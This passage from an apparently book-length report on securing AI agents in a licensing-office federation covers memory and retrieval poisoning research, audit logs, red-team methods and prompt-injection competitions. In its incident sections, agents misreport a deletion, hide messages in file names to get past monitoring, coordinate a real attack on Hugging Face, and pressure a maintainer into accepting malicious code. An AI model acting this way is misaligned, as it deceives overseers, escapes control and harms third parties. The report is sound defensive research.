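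### One false entry over a year

Suppose the haulier from the worked example gets a licence on 1 March because the intake agent summarised the neighbour's revocation as resolved. The table shows what happens to the entry after that, using invented dates.

| Date | What happens | What the reader doesn't see |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The recorder enters the licence and notes that no revocation is in force | The haulier's letter, which stays in the case file |
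| 2 March | The office's search index copies the entry | Who approved it, and on what evidence |
| 20 March | The neighbouring authority reads the entry and reinstates the firm | That the waste office had relied on the neighbour's own record |
| 10 June | The haulier's sister company applies, and the assessment agent cites the entry as evidence of good conduct | That a model first described the revocation as resolved |
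| The following March | At renewal, the intake agent reads the office's entry and the neighbour's reinstatement | That both go back to the same letter |

At renewal, the two authorities' records agree, but the haulier is the only source for the claim. In Biba's terms, the claim rose from integrity level 1 to level 3 without anyone verifying it, and the haulier did nothing after the first application.

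A scan of the register for planted instructions would find none, because the entry contains only a false fact in the correct format. The office could have its agents fetch the original revocation notice at each renewal instead of relying on the old entry. They would also need to find out why the neighbour's status changed, since the neighbour's current record supports the mistake.

### Poisoned agent memory

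Many agents also keep a memory, made up of notes that the software saves in one session and supplies to the model in later ones. For example, the waste office's agents might note how each partner uses certain terms. Notes that several agents read are also a shared record. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways an agent comes to write a note. It may follow an explicit instruction to remember something, apply a standing policy of saving useful facts, summarise a conversation that has grown too long, or turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. The software typically stores the note without any check.

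Early attacks needed privileged access. AgentPoison (2024) assumed an attacker who could write directly to the agent's memory store. MINJA (2025) needed only an ordinary user's messages, with reported success rates above 70% on most datasets. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested MINJA on a health-records assistant whose users share one memory, under conditions less favourable to the attack. The planted notes make the assistant look up the wrong patient.

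In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) gave six models released that year a document designed to plant a false memory about the user. Dash and colleagues ran 3,240 cases on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both using the model GPT-OSS-120B. The table shows how often the planted material later changed an agent's behaviour.

| Experiment | What the attacker planted | Behaviour changed later | Follow-up |
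|---|---|---|---|
| Pulipaka and colleagues | One document | 41–74% for answers and 3–66% for actions, depending on the model | One later session |
| Dash and colleagues | One hostile input | About 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES | One later session |
| Sunil and colleagues | Two messages | 62% with an empty memory and 7% with six genuine entries (GPT-4o-mini) | The next clean question |

Each figure for Dash and colleagues is the share of inputs that the agent stored multiplied by the share of stored notes that later had an effect, averaged over the types of attack. No experiment in the table followed a note for weeks or through many cases. A stored note doesn't fade by itself, though, so the effect could last until someone deletes the note or the software stops retrieving it.

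Because OpenClaw and HERMES ran the same model, the gap between them comes from the software. HERMES saves notes more readily and puts them into every new session. OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent requests it.

The figures for Pulipaka and colleagues come from later questions on a related subject. On unrelated questions, the attack succeeded in at most 5% of cases. That lower rate gives a register little protection, because an agent handling a firm's renewal looks up that firm's entry every time.

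Genuine entries in the health assistant's memory made the attack less effective. When the memory already held six genuine entries, two of them about the same patient, the attack's success rate fell from 62% to about 7%. In a version with four planted messages, the rate rose from 6% to 38% when the assistant retrieved ten entries at a time instead of three. Sunil and colleagues used one pair of patients and small, older models, so the exact figures mean little for a current system. A false entry in a register would have no genuine ones to compete with, because a register normally holds one current entry for each licence.

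*MemPoison* (2026) compares the routes by which false notes reach agents. Without a defence, all ten agents tested were vulnerable, with corruption rates between 55% and 67%. Notes from other agents or tool results did more damage than notes from users. In a federation, most outside material arrives by these two routes.

Filters designed for prompt injection give only partial protection. Dash and colleagues tested four, and the best, PromptArmor, flagged 68% of hostile inputs and 1% of harmless ones. It caught 84% of inputs with recognisable signs of an attack, such as a command to remember something, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary facts or past experience. Adapting it to memory attacks didn't improve the result.

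Warnings to models worked well for some and badly for others. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, Kimi K2.6 stored 95% of false memories about the user's preferences and beliefs. An automatically tuned warning cut this to 6.2%, but an attack adapted to the warning raised it again to 64.6%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same warning kept the rate at zero even against the adapted attack.

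Sunil and colleagues tried a different defence, in which a model helps to give each proposed note a trust score. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 notes it scored, including harmless ones. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 notes with a perfect score, and 54 of them were poisoned. The score reflected the model's confidence more than the truth of the note. The system also reduces the trust given to notes as they age, but this would have removed none of the 82. Age would also be a poor guide for a register, since a four-year-old licence can still be valid.

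Simple measures can still stop crude attacks. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) points out that one earlier attack worked only if the agent stored the same text hundreds of times, so software that removes duplicates would stop it.

### Poisoned retrieval stores

A retrieval store is a searchable collection of documents, such as the waste office's search index or a library of its regulations. The software finds the few passages closest to a question and adds them to the model's input.

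PoisonedRAG, a 2024 attack, planted five passages for each question it targeted. Each passage had to rank high in the search and lead the model to the attacker's answer. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) reports that, in a 2026 reproduction, the attack succeeded less often as the store grew from tens of documents to more than a thousand.

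However, a large store can still be vulnerable, because the number of documents on the same subject matters more than the total. In *ImportSnare* (2025), attacks on a store of programming manuals began to succeed more often once planted pages exceeded 3% of the pages on the target subject, which was only 0.01% of the whole store. If the waste office's index held 30 documents about the haulier and one of them was planted, the share would be 1/30 ≈ 3.3%, no matter how many documents the index held about other firms.

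Planting more documents doesn't always help an attacker. The experiments in *CamoDocs* (2026) used ten documents per question, or 1,000 in a store of 5.2 million. Adding too many made them form a distinct cluster, which a filter could find more easily. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) uses one document per question and counts the effect as persistent if the false answer survives three rewordings of the question. This measures how well the attack withstands rewording, but not how long it lasts.

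The evidence for defences is mixed. In one set of tests in *RAGuard* (2026), attacks succeeded about 10% of the time when a tenth of the store was poisoned and 3% when a fifth was. A defence that removes one influential passage from suspicious search results stopped every measured attack. But each condition had only 33 to 190 questions that an attack could affect, and zero successes in 33 attempts would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 9%.

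*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) describes a detector that caught 88% of planted passages when the software retrieved five documents, with a false alarm rate of 13%. With ten documents, it caught 99%, but the false alarm rate rose to 58%. An office that retrieves more documents to dilute a planted one could therefore lose over half its honest evidence to the filter. The waste office can avoid much of this problem by having its agents look up licences by number directly in the register and use the search index only for background.

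### Tamper-evident logs

To trace a bad entry, staff need a log that nobody can alter without leaving evidence. A common design is the hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and it changes if any part of the data changes. Each line of the log includes the fingerprint of the line before it:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Suppose an insider alters line 5 of a 100-line log. Its fingerprint no longer matches the one recorded in line 6, so a routine check finds the change. The insider could recompute every line from 6 to 100, but the final fingerprint would then differ from any copy saved earlier. Members of a federation can hold these copies for one another. Without an outside copy, an administrator who controls the whole log could rewrite it undetected.

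An append-only log preserves false entries as well as true ones. The chain can prove that the haulier's entry hasn't changed since 1 March, but it provides no evidence that the entry was right then. To correct it, the office adds a later entry that supersedes it, and agents must then read the current status instead of the full history. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites an experiment in which agents with append-only memory did worse than agents with no memory once earlier facts had reversed. Withdrawing the contradicted entries kept the agents accurate.

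### Signed delegation histories

When work crosses organisations, investigators also need to know who asked whom to do it. Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a paper from August 2026, propose a signed record for every output that an agent releases. The runtime, meaning the software that runs the agent, takes a fingerprint of the output and signs it together with:

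- the name of the organisation running the agent
- the creation and expiry times
- a one-time number that exposes reuse
- a reference to the task that led to this one
- the number of steps back to the start.

The model doesn't hold the key or fill in these fields. When one organisation hands a task to another, both sign a statement recording the handover. If the waste office's agent asked the neighbour's agent to check a revocation, the record could later show that the neighbour's runtime released that exact reply and that the waste office had authorised the request.

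The scheme requires four trusted components. The runtime has to sign what it actually released, and the signing key has to stay secret. The registry of approved organisations has to keep impostors out. The verifier, the program that checks the records, has to apply every rule correctly. The agent doesn't have to be trusted, because the scheme is designed for agents that may misbehave. If planted text misleads the neighbour's agent, the runtime will still sign the false reply. Liu and Yu therefore present the records as evidence for investigations and don't claim that the records prevent prompt injection.

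Liu and Yu tested three versions of the scheme on 27,000 altered histories, for example with a middle step removed or a branch moved from one history to another. The verifier rejected all of them. They treat this as a check that the program follows its own rules, not as a measure of security, because they chose the kinds of alteration in advance. In a separate test across three cloud servers, all 1,000 valid histories passed, and each took about 5 milliseconds to verify.

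Someone who steals the neighbour's key can sign false replies in its name. In the two simpler versions, where only the organisation receiving the task signs, the thief can also invent a request from the waste office. The version with two signatures rejects the invented request because the thief doesn't have the waste office's key. The thief can still rewrite the steps inside the neighbour's own organisation, and a thief with both keys can also forge the handover. Requiring the second signature means that the handover fails if the waste office's signing service is offline.

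After a key is stolen, the office should treat every record signed with it as doubtful, back to the earliest possible date of the theft. The creation times in the records can't show which ones were signed before the theft, because a thief can put any creation time in a record. The office therefore needs its own log of when each record arrived. It also has to warn the other members, since Liu and Yu's prototype can block a key at one verifier but doesn't reliably pass the block on to others.

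### Finding every decision that relied on an entry

Signed outputs show what left each organisation, but not how a claim moved through an agent's notes and summaries before it affected a decision. In their November 2026 paper, Shah and Kathrotia propose a record for each movement of data between the model's working text, the session history, the memory and outside systems. Each record contains fingerprints of the input and output, labels for source and sensitivity, the approval in force, and the results of any checks. Staff can follow these records backwards from a bad entry to its cause, and forwards to everything that relied on it.

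Shah and Kathrotia tested this on 240 runs, half of which contained a deliberate fault. The full records were enough to find the exact step that caused the fault in 98.3% of the faulty runs. Without the links between inputs and outputs, the figure fell to 48.3%, and with only a log of tool calls it was 16.7%. Most records took well under a tenth of a millisecond to write. But the records were designed to expose these kinds of fault, and none of the runs came from a live system, so the success rate in a real office could be much lower.

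Taint labels also have to survive each summary. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of software that merges an agent's memories. In 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model, the software kept a claim but dropped the limits that its source placed on its use. At the waste office, "the haulier says the revocation has ended" could become "the revocation has ended". Conversely, a label can spread too far, as with Biba's low-water mark, until one applicant's letter marks the whole file as untrusted. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising trusted and untrusted material separately, or recording the source of each claim.

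The difference matters when staff decide which cases to reopen. Suppose the office discovers the haulier's false entry after 30 weeks, and the federation's members together make 30 decisions a week that could draw on the register.

- With no record of use, staff would have to consider 30 × 30 = 900 decisions.
- A log of who opened the entry might list 60. Many of those wouldn't have relied on it, and the list would leave out any decision that relied on it only indirectly.
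- Labels on individual claims might show that 6 decisions used the entry as evidence, and that 13 more relied on one of those 6.

Including the original grant, there are 1 + 6 + 13 = 20 decisions to reopen. If the waste office made 8 of them, it can reopen those itself and has to ask its partners about the other 12. Staff would reconsider each case without the false entry, and some of the decisions would probably stand.

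Gaps in the records compound along the chain. If the records capture each link 90% of the time, staff have a 90% chance of finding a decision one step from the entry and an 81% chance (0.9²) of finding one two steps away. On average, they would miss about three of the 19 dependent decisions (6 × 0.1 + 13 × 0.19 ≈ 3.1), assuming each has only one route back to the entry. The red team's test of assumption 6 can measure how many decisions staff miss if the dummy system also contains a known number of decisions that rely on the planted entry.

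### Quarantine and correction

The office can limit how many decisions it has to reopen by quarantining new entries. A quarantined entry would be visible, but agents couldn't cite it as evidence for another decision. If the office had caught the mistake in the haulier's entry during quarantine, it would have had one decision to reopen instead of 20. The office has to use this time to seek independent evidence, for instance from the court that heard the revocation case, because waiting alone doesn't reveal a mistake. In lower-risk cases, the firm could start work while its entry was still in quarantine, so an honest applicant wouldn't be delayed.

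Correcting a register entry isn't enough once other work depends on it. In *AgentRewind* (August 2026), Zhuang, Chen and colleagues built a system that saves matching checkpoints of an agent's working text and its files. An agent that gets stuck can restore both to an earlier point while keeping a note of what went wrong. Agents starting from 50 failed runs on engineering tasks recovered in 30% of cases with the system and 8% without it.

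The full system, which restored both the files and the agent's working text, succeeded 87.8% of the time on the main set of tasks. Success fell to 65.9% when it restored only the files and to 43.9% when it restored only the text. The experiment covered ordinary errors, not attacks, but a licensing office has a similar problem. After correcting the haulier's entry, it also has to remove the false claim from its agents' memories, any open sessions and the search index. It may also have to clear the model server's cache. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which text left in such a cache after an abandoned attempt changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases.

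AgentRewind cannot undo network requests or calls to outside services, and Zhuang and colleagues leave recovery across several systems to future work. Rewinding would also work badly for a register, because restoring the version from 28 February would delete every honest decision recorded since then. The waste office therefore has to correct the entry by adding a new one and persuade its partners to do the same.

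It cannot reverse the neighbour's reinstatement of the haulier, but it can send a signed correction that identifies the entry and its version, the false claim, and the date from which the claim was false. The federation's agreement could require each member to mark any dependent entries as disputed, search its own records, and report by a deadline which decisions it has reopened and which it can't trace. Some members may have to hear the firm before they change anything. Corrections also need the same checks as new entries, because otherwise an attacker could use a false correction to stop an honest firm from operating.

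The neighbour's reinstatement could still undo the correction. If its record doesn't show that it relied on the waste office's entry, the office's agents may treat the reinstatement as new evidence that the haulier is fit and draft the same false entry again. The record therefore needs a label naming that entry, and the recorder should not count the reinstatement as support for it.

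## Red-team exercises: design, results and limits

The waste office's threat model ends with a list of tests, at least one for each assumption. In a red-team exercise, people run these tests on a working copy of the system and try to make the assumptions fail. One successful attack proves that the system has a weakness, but a failed attack is limited evidence that it is secure, because testers can try only a few of the things an attacker might.

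### Planning and running an exercise

The team first needs written authorization. The document should name the systems, accounts and dates it covers, list forbidden actions, and identify someone who can stop the exercise at any hour. Whoever signs it must have authority over every system and account it covers. The head of the waste office, for example, can permit an attack on the recorder but not on the tax office's database.

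Next, the team builds a copy of the whole system with the same model versions, standing instructions and permissions, but with invented firms, test keys, a dummy register and stand-ins for the three partners. The copy also needs the path from the register back to the office's agents, so that the team can test a renewal. The team should list the differences from the live system that remain. For example, an official who knows an exercise is under way will probably read the files more carefully than usual.

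The early runs test one assumption at a time, so that a failure points to a particular repair. In later runs, the team treats one agent as compromised. A tester writes the intake agent's output by hand and can include anything the agent's permissions allow. This shows how far a compromised intake agent could get, regardless of how hard it is to compromise. Most of the result therefore still holds if the office changes the agent's model. The team then does the same with the assessment agent and gate 2.

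A language model assigned to play a compromised agent may play it badly. In one simulation of democratic decision-making, ten language-model agents decided over 30 rounds how to invest shared resources. Some had instructions to run the resources down while appearing reasonable. The experimenters varied the share of saboteurs from 0% to 90% and compared direct, representative and liquid democracy (in which voters can delegate their votes). The saboteurs drifted towards cooperation despite their instructions, and the group's decisions broke down only when there were very many saboteurs. This result may reflect robust voting systems or weak saboteurs. A red team should therefore check that its simulated attacker does real damage to an undefended copy of the system before crediting a defence with stopping it.

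The team also injects faults at each handoff. It might swap two fields, remove an origin label, deliver a message twice, or delay a message until the approval has expired. The waste office's main line has seven handoffs, so these four faults give 28 combinations before any repeats. None of these faults requires an attacker, and several could occur during normal operation.

After a repair, the team repeats the attack that worked, then tries new attacks designed with knowledge of the repair. It also runs honest cases, because a repair that blocks the haulier by refusing every file with a remark would be useless.

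Reid and colleagues (2025) recommend staged testing that gradually increases exposure to possible harm. They treat red teaming as one method alongside simulations, observational data and comparisons with a baseline. After the exercise, the waste office could run its agents on real cases without write access, then let them handle a few low-risk requests.

Several of the twelve categories in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) could be used to test the waste office's assumptions. Knowledge base poisoning concerns whether existing records are safe to read, untraceability concerns whether staff can trace a bad write, and "checker-out-of-the-loop" concerns whether the official can intervene. None of the twelve titles refers to a genuine partner that signs a false record, so the office would have to add that test.

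The guide (Huang et al., 2025) leaves out threat modelling, risk ranking and detailed repair plans. It is written for experienced security testers in organisations that already have an expert team for the work. A small licensing office would probably have to hire one, and would still need to decide which findings matter most.

### What to count

For each attack, the team should record whether the hostile material reached an agent (received), whether an agent then drafted or requested the wrong action (proposed), and whether that action took effect (committed). The invented figures below show why a single success rate isn't enough.

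| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks sent | 200 | 200 |
| Received | 200 | 10 |
| Proposed | 40 | 8 |
| Committed | 2 | 2 |

Both designs let 1% of attacks through, but design B depends almost entirely on a filter in front of its agents. Two of the ten attacks that passed the filter reached the register, or 20%, compared with 1% in design A. An applicant who got around the filter would therefore face much weaker defences in design B. Ten attacks are too few for a firm figure, since the true rate could be from about 3% to 56%, but the office now knows to test the defences behind the filter next.

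When a wrong action takes effect, the team should also record who noticed it, how long that took, and whether staff managed to undo it.

### How little a clean result proves

Suppose the team makes 100 independent attempts to get a false entry into the dummy register, and all of them fail. If the true success rate were 3%, the chance of 100 failures in a row would be 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 4.8%. A rate of about 3% is therefore still just compatible with the result at 95% confidence. For n attempts without a success, the highest compatible rate is

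p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Highest rate still compatible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Even a 3% attack success rate is too high if an applicant can keep resubmitting. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand, the team would need about 3,000 attempts without a success. Software can run that many overnight, but an official who checks 48 drafts a day would need more than 60 working days, so the office can only roughly measure how often attacks get past human review.

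Small samples also make it hard to tell whether a repair worked. Suppose eight of 100 attacks succeed before a repair and three of 100 succeed afterwards. If the repair had done nothing, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear roughly one time in six.

The formula is valid only if the attempts are independent and resemble those a real attacker would make. Running one hostile text 100 times doesn't meet that condition, because the results give almost no evidence about how other wordings would perform. The team should report how many different attacks it tried as well as how many runs it made.

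*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in January 2025, reports that five attacks with different goals succeeded 57% of the time on average when tried once, and 80% when tried 25 times each. If every try had had an independent 57% chance of success, the second average would have been almost 100%. Some attacks therefore seem to work quickly and others hardly ever.

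CAISI also warns that an average across attacks hides differences in harm. One of its five attacks sent a harmless e-mail to a stranger, while another copied and deleted the user's largest files and sent a ransom demand. For the same reason, the waste office should report misdirected letters separately from wrongly granted licences.

### Attackers who adapt

A fixed set of attacks becomes easier to resist over time because developers learn about the attacks and train models against them, whereas a real attacker can adapt to the new defence. CAISI measured the effect of such adaptation on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024. The strongest published attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model using one set of tasks and tested them on tasks they had set aside, where the strongest new attack succeeded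 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings that they were not designed for.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) reports that attacks reused from public competitions now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But when the researchers used more capable AI systems as attackers, every model they tested became significantly less resistant. The low success rate of reused attacks is therefore not enough to show that developers have nearly solved prompt injection.

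The same caution applies to any defence tested only against old attacks, including the four defences that Paul and Nandy combined. To test a defence fairly, the waste office should tell its red team how the defence works and give the team several rounds to get past it. The team should also receive the feedback a real attacker would get, such as the letter of reasons that a refused applicant can use to revise the next application. The team can then report how many attempts or hours it needed for its first success, which is more informative than a success rate alone.

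### Public competitions

Public competitions attract far more testers than one office could hire. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Participants tried to make agents break their own rules in simulated settings such as healthcare and finance. Automated judges scored the attempts, and government experts could rule on appeals.

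*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later three-week competition on the same platform, limited to hostile text in material that an agent reads. To succeed, an attack usually had to cause a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. These conditions match the waste office well, because the official there sees the agents' summary and not everything they did.

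| | Zou and colleagues | Dziemian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prizes | $171,800 | $40,000 |

The success rate depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. In the later competition, participants could try an attack and see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attempt for judging. Dividing the successes by all attempts gives 3.2%, but dividing them by the 67,634 submissions gives 12.8%. For the earlier competition, the numbers in the table give about 3.4%, while *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports an overall rate of 12.7%, based on user sessions. An office comparing two products should check that their vendors used the same denominator.

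On the session-based measure, hostile text in outside material succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct messages from a user. The difference is large enough to support testing partner documents more heavily than the applicant's chat window. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates themselves are probably outdated.

In the later competition, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even against Opus, participants found at least one successful attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. Successes kept accumulating at a fairly steady pace against every model, so there was no sign that participants were running out of attacks.

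Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound for attacks that get only one turn with the agent. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing the hostile text, and they knew exactly which action to cause. A haulier would know much less about the waste office's agents. But a haulier can reapply for months and adjust each application, which the competition didn't test. The results also depend a good deal on a few skilled participants. Several developers whose models were tested helped design the scenarios, and some of their staff co-wrote the paper.

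The most useful result for the waste office is that attacks that succeed against one model can also succeed against others. When the researchers reran a selection of 2,679 successful attacks, those that had succeeded against Opus worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus. If the assessment agent uses a strong model and gate 2 uses a weaker one from another company, a text that misleads the assessment agent may have a fair chance of misleading gate 2 as well. The office should therefore test gate 2 with texts that have misled the assessment agent.

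These competitions are now held regularly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds through August 2026 and a three-week public contest with large prizes for attacks on agent software in commercial use. The report calls this contest the largest and most realistic of its kind, but Beam's developer is one of the contest's sponsors. The published competitions test agents in separate scenarios and don't follow a false record through several gates into a register that partners read.

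### Exercises with several agents

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports a looser exercise. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents that had e-mail accounts, persistent memory, chat channels and control of their own virtual machines. Four agents ran Kimi K2.5 and two ran Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches, and the paper describes eleven cases in detail.

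In one case, an outsider asked an agent for the social security number in an e-mail, and the agent refused. When the outsider asked for the whole e-mail, the agent provided it, including the number and bank and medical details. A test limited to the first request would have counted the defence as successful. The waste office should therefore test several ways of requesting a competitor's tax debt, including asking for the document that contains it.

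In another case, someone other than the owner asked an agent to delete a confidential e-mail. The agent had no tool for deleting e-mail, so it wiped its own local mail set-up and reported that the secret was gone. The message was still in the online mailbox, and the owner had to reinstall the mail software. A red team should therefore count committed actions from the register, never from an agent's report.

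Shapira and colleagues aimed to show that such failures can happen, not how often they do, and they also report several attacks that failed. Their agents could run commands and use tools without restriction and, in some cases, had administrator rights. An office with a separate recorder and narrow permissions should be harder to damage. But an unscripted exercise like theirs can reveal problems that a test plan missed, so the waste office could spend a few days on one after its planned tests.

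*When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents* describes a more controlled test by Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks. The team attacked a demonstration application built with Amazon Bedrock's multi-agent feature, in which a supervising agent passed requests about household energy to three specialist agents. The testers had only the access of an ordinary user, through a chat window.

The testers identified the specialist agents, obtained descriptions of their instructions and tools, and made one agent open a fraudulent ticket requesting a refund. The tool's log showed that the call went through with the attacker's wording. The test ended there, so it doesn't show whether anyone would have paid the refund. In the terms used above, the ticket was committed but the payment was only proposed.

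Unit 42 found no vulnerability in Bedrock itself. The testers demonstrated their attacks with Bedrock's built-in protection against prompt attacks switched off, and the protection stopped all of them once enabled. This is good evidence that customers should enable it, but weaker evidence that it would stop a determined attacker, because the testers report no attacks adapted to it. Palo Alto Networks also advertises its own products in the article, though the finding about Bedrock favours Amazon.

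### Testing a federation together

The waste office can't authorise attacks on its partners, so each organisation can test only its own part. The haulier's attack crosses from one organisation to another, so none of these separate tests would cover it. A joint exercise needs three agreements in advance.

The members first agree on consent. Each member authorises tests of its own systems in writing and checks whether its suppliers allow them. Unit 42 used only agents and accounts that its researchers owned, and it worked with Amazon's security team. The members must also agree that any member can stop the exercise immediately, because a fault in one test system could spread to another.

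Members also need a shared test environment. Ideally, each supplies a test version of its own agents, with keys that work nowhere else. If a member can't do this, its staff should at least supply realistic records and explain what they would do with each reply, because a stand-in built by the waste office would share that office's interpretation of "closed". If a member refuses to take part, the others can still include it in the tests as a black box.

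Disclosure rules are harder to agree on, because a working attack is a research finding that people can also use to cause harm. The competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe set a useful precedent. Each developer received the attacks on its own models and on open models. The UK and US government institutes received everything, and CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that CAISI will use the data to improve its own measurements. The public received the test software and 95 attacks on one open model, none of which had worked on any closed model.

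A federation could similarly give each member full details of its own failures and let a neutral body, such as a national cyber security agency, hold the complete record. Other members would receive a description of the weakness, without the attack text, and a repair date. Weaknesses that members may share need an exception. If a text defeats the waste office's intake agent and the neighbour's agent uses the same model, the neighbour should hear immediately and have a safe way to test its own agent against the text.

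The agreement should also specify what happens if a member doesn't make a repair. The other members may not be able to force the repair, but they can stop accepting the affected field or require an official to check every record that uses it.

### Tests that reach real systems

A red-team exercise puts attack instructions, capable models and working tools in one place, so it can cause the kind of harm it is meant to prevent. *Agents of Chaos* includes a minor example. After the e-mail incident, the agent's owner asked it to summarise the previous day and post about it. The agent published a long account on Moltbook, a social network for agents, and an agent outside the laboratory then put the first agent on a list of offenders.

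Two more serious incidents became public in August 2026. At a security conference on 5 August, OpenAI researchers described how agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had coordinated a real attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, reports that OpenAI had deliberately switched off its monitoring for these evaluations and used models that refused hacking tasks less often. The agents had no approved way to communicate, so they left messages in file names in an internal package manager, which supplies software components. OpenAI cleared this message board without noticing what it was, and the agents eventually rebuilt it.

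A day before that talk, the UK AI Security Institute announced that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a real supply-chain attack during a cybersecurity test. The model pressured the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Copies of the model also used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs, and some used accounts that other agents had created.

Both incidents happened in tests of hacking ability, where the models had unusual tools and a reason to look for weaknesses. A licensing agent is much less likely to attack another company, but it could still send a test letter to a real haulier or write a false entry where a partner might read it. Coordination between runs would also undermine the statistics, because 100 runs are no longer 100 independent trials if an agent can read what another learned in an earlier run.

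The incidents suggest several isolation rules for the waste office:

- The test system has no route to the internet or to any live system. If a test needs an outside service, the team builds a stand-in.
- Test accounts and keys work only in the test system. The live register rejects any entry with a test number.
- Each run starts with clean memory and files. Runs share no place where an agent can write, including logs, caches and stores of software components.
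- Monitoring stays on throughout and runs outside the agents' reach. Any attempt to connect to an outside address stops the exercise.
- The team names a person to contact partners if something escapes, and gives that person their contact details before the first run.

If the office uses a language model as a monitor, it should choose one from a different family from those under test, as Anderson recommends. Before the exercise starts, someone should also test the monitor by making a harmless connection attempt from inside the test system and checking that the alarm goes off and the system stops.

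## Incidents and observations in deployed systems

Red teams choose their own attacks and run them on a copy of the system, so their results don't show whether the same attacks would work on a live one. A confirmed incident proves that an attack can work on a live system, with real permissions and staff who weren't expecting a test. It can't establish how often such attacks happen, because most failures never become public. Victims may not notice them, may have no duty to report them, or may prefer to keep quiet.

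The published cases aren't a fair sample either. Security companies tend to publicise flaws that their own products address, and researchers sometimes publish because the system's owner ignored a private warning.

### Counting hostile text

One way around this problem is to count attempts directly in places anyone can read. Moltbook, the social network for agents, is an obvious place to look because nearly all its intended readers are language models. For *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem*, Riegler and Gautam (2026) collected 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments from about 72 hours at the end of January 2026. They counted 506 posts (2.6%) with embedded instructions meant to manipulate the agents reading them.

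They don't say how they decided which posts qualified. The total of 506 also counts posts rather than distinct attacks. One account wrote 60 of the posts, and 59 of those were duplicates that asked readers to upvote the post and follow certain accounts. There were therefore at most 447 different texts, and possibly far fewer.

Riegler and Gautam counted commands in comments separately and found 28, of which one account wrote 17. Their sample contained nearly half of the platform's posts but only about 1% of its comments, so the count for comments could be very inaccurate.

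The abstract of *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* concludes that manipulation between agents is "both effective and scalable". The data support "scalable" better than "effective", because nobody measured whether any agent obeyed injected instructions. An agent that read 100 typical posts would have encountered two or three injections, but their effect would have depended on the agent's model and permissions. Some manifestos on the site had tens of thousands of upvotes, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the votes came from persuaded agents or from vote manipulation.

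A licensing office's agents might look up a firm's website. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive whose monthly snapshots each contain 2 to 3 billion web pages. Software first looked for typical phrases. Google's Gemini model then classified the intent of each suspicious passage and judged whether it fitted the rest of the page, and people reviewed the results. Gemini and the human reviewers were needed because most of the early matches were articles and research papers about prompt injection.

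Much of what remained was fairly harmless. Some site owners played pranks on AI assistants, and others asked for favourable summaries or told agents to stay away. One site tried to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading, which could tie up an office's agents even if they ignored every instruction on it. Google found a few attempts to steal data and some pages with commands to delete the reader's files, but judged them crude and unlikely to work.

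The number of pages in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the absolute figures needed to judge whether this rise was due to chance. Chance could easily explain an increase from 25 pages to 33, but not one from 2,500 to 3,300. A change in the sites that the archive visited could also have contributed.

The search also missed most social media, because the archive skips sites that require a login. It could miss unusual wording too. A careful haulier would write something like "please treat this matter as cleared", which contains no typical phrase, so the search would probably have missed it.

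Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares Google's results with a study by Forcepoint, a security company. Neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint found the same templates on several sites, which it takes as a sign of organised tools and not just isolated experiments. Both studies count what people have published for agents to read, so neither measures how many agents followed it.

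### Hidden text in papers for peer review

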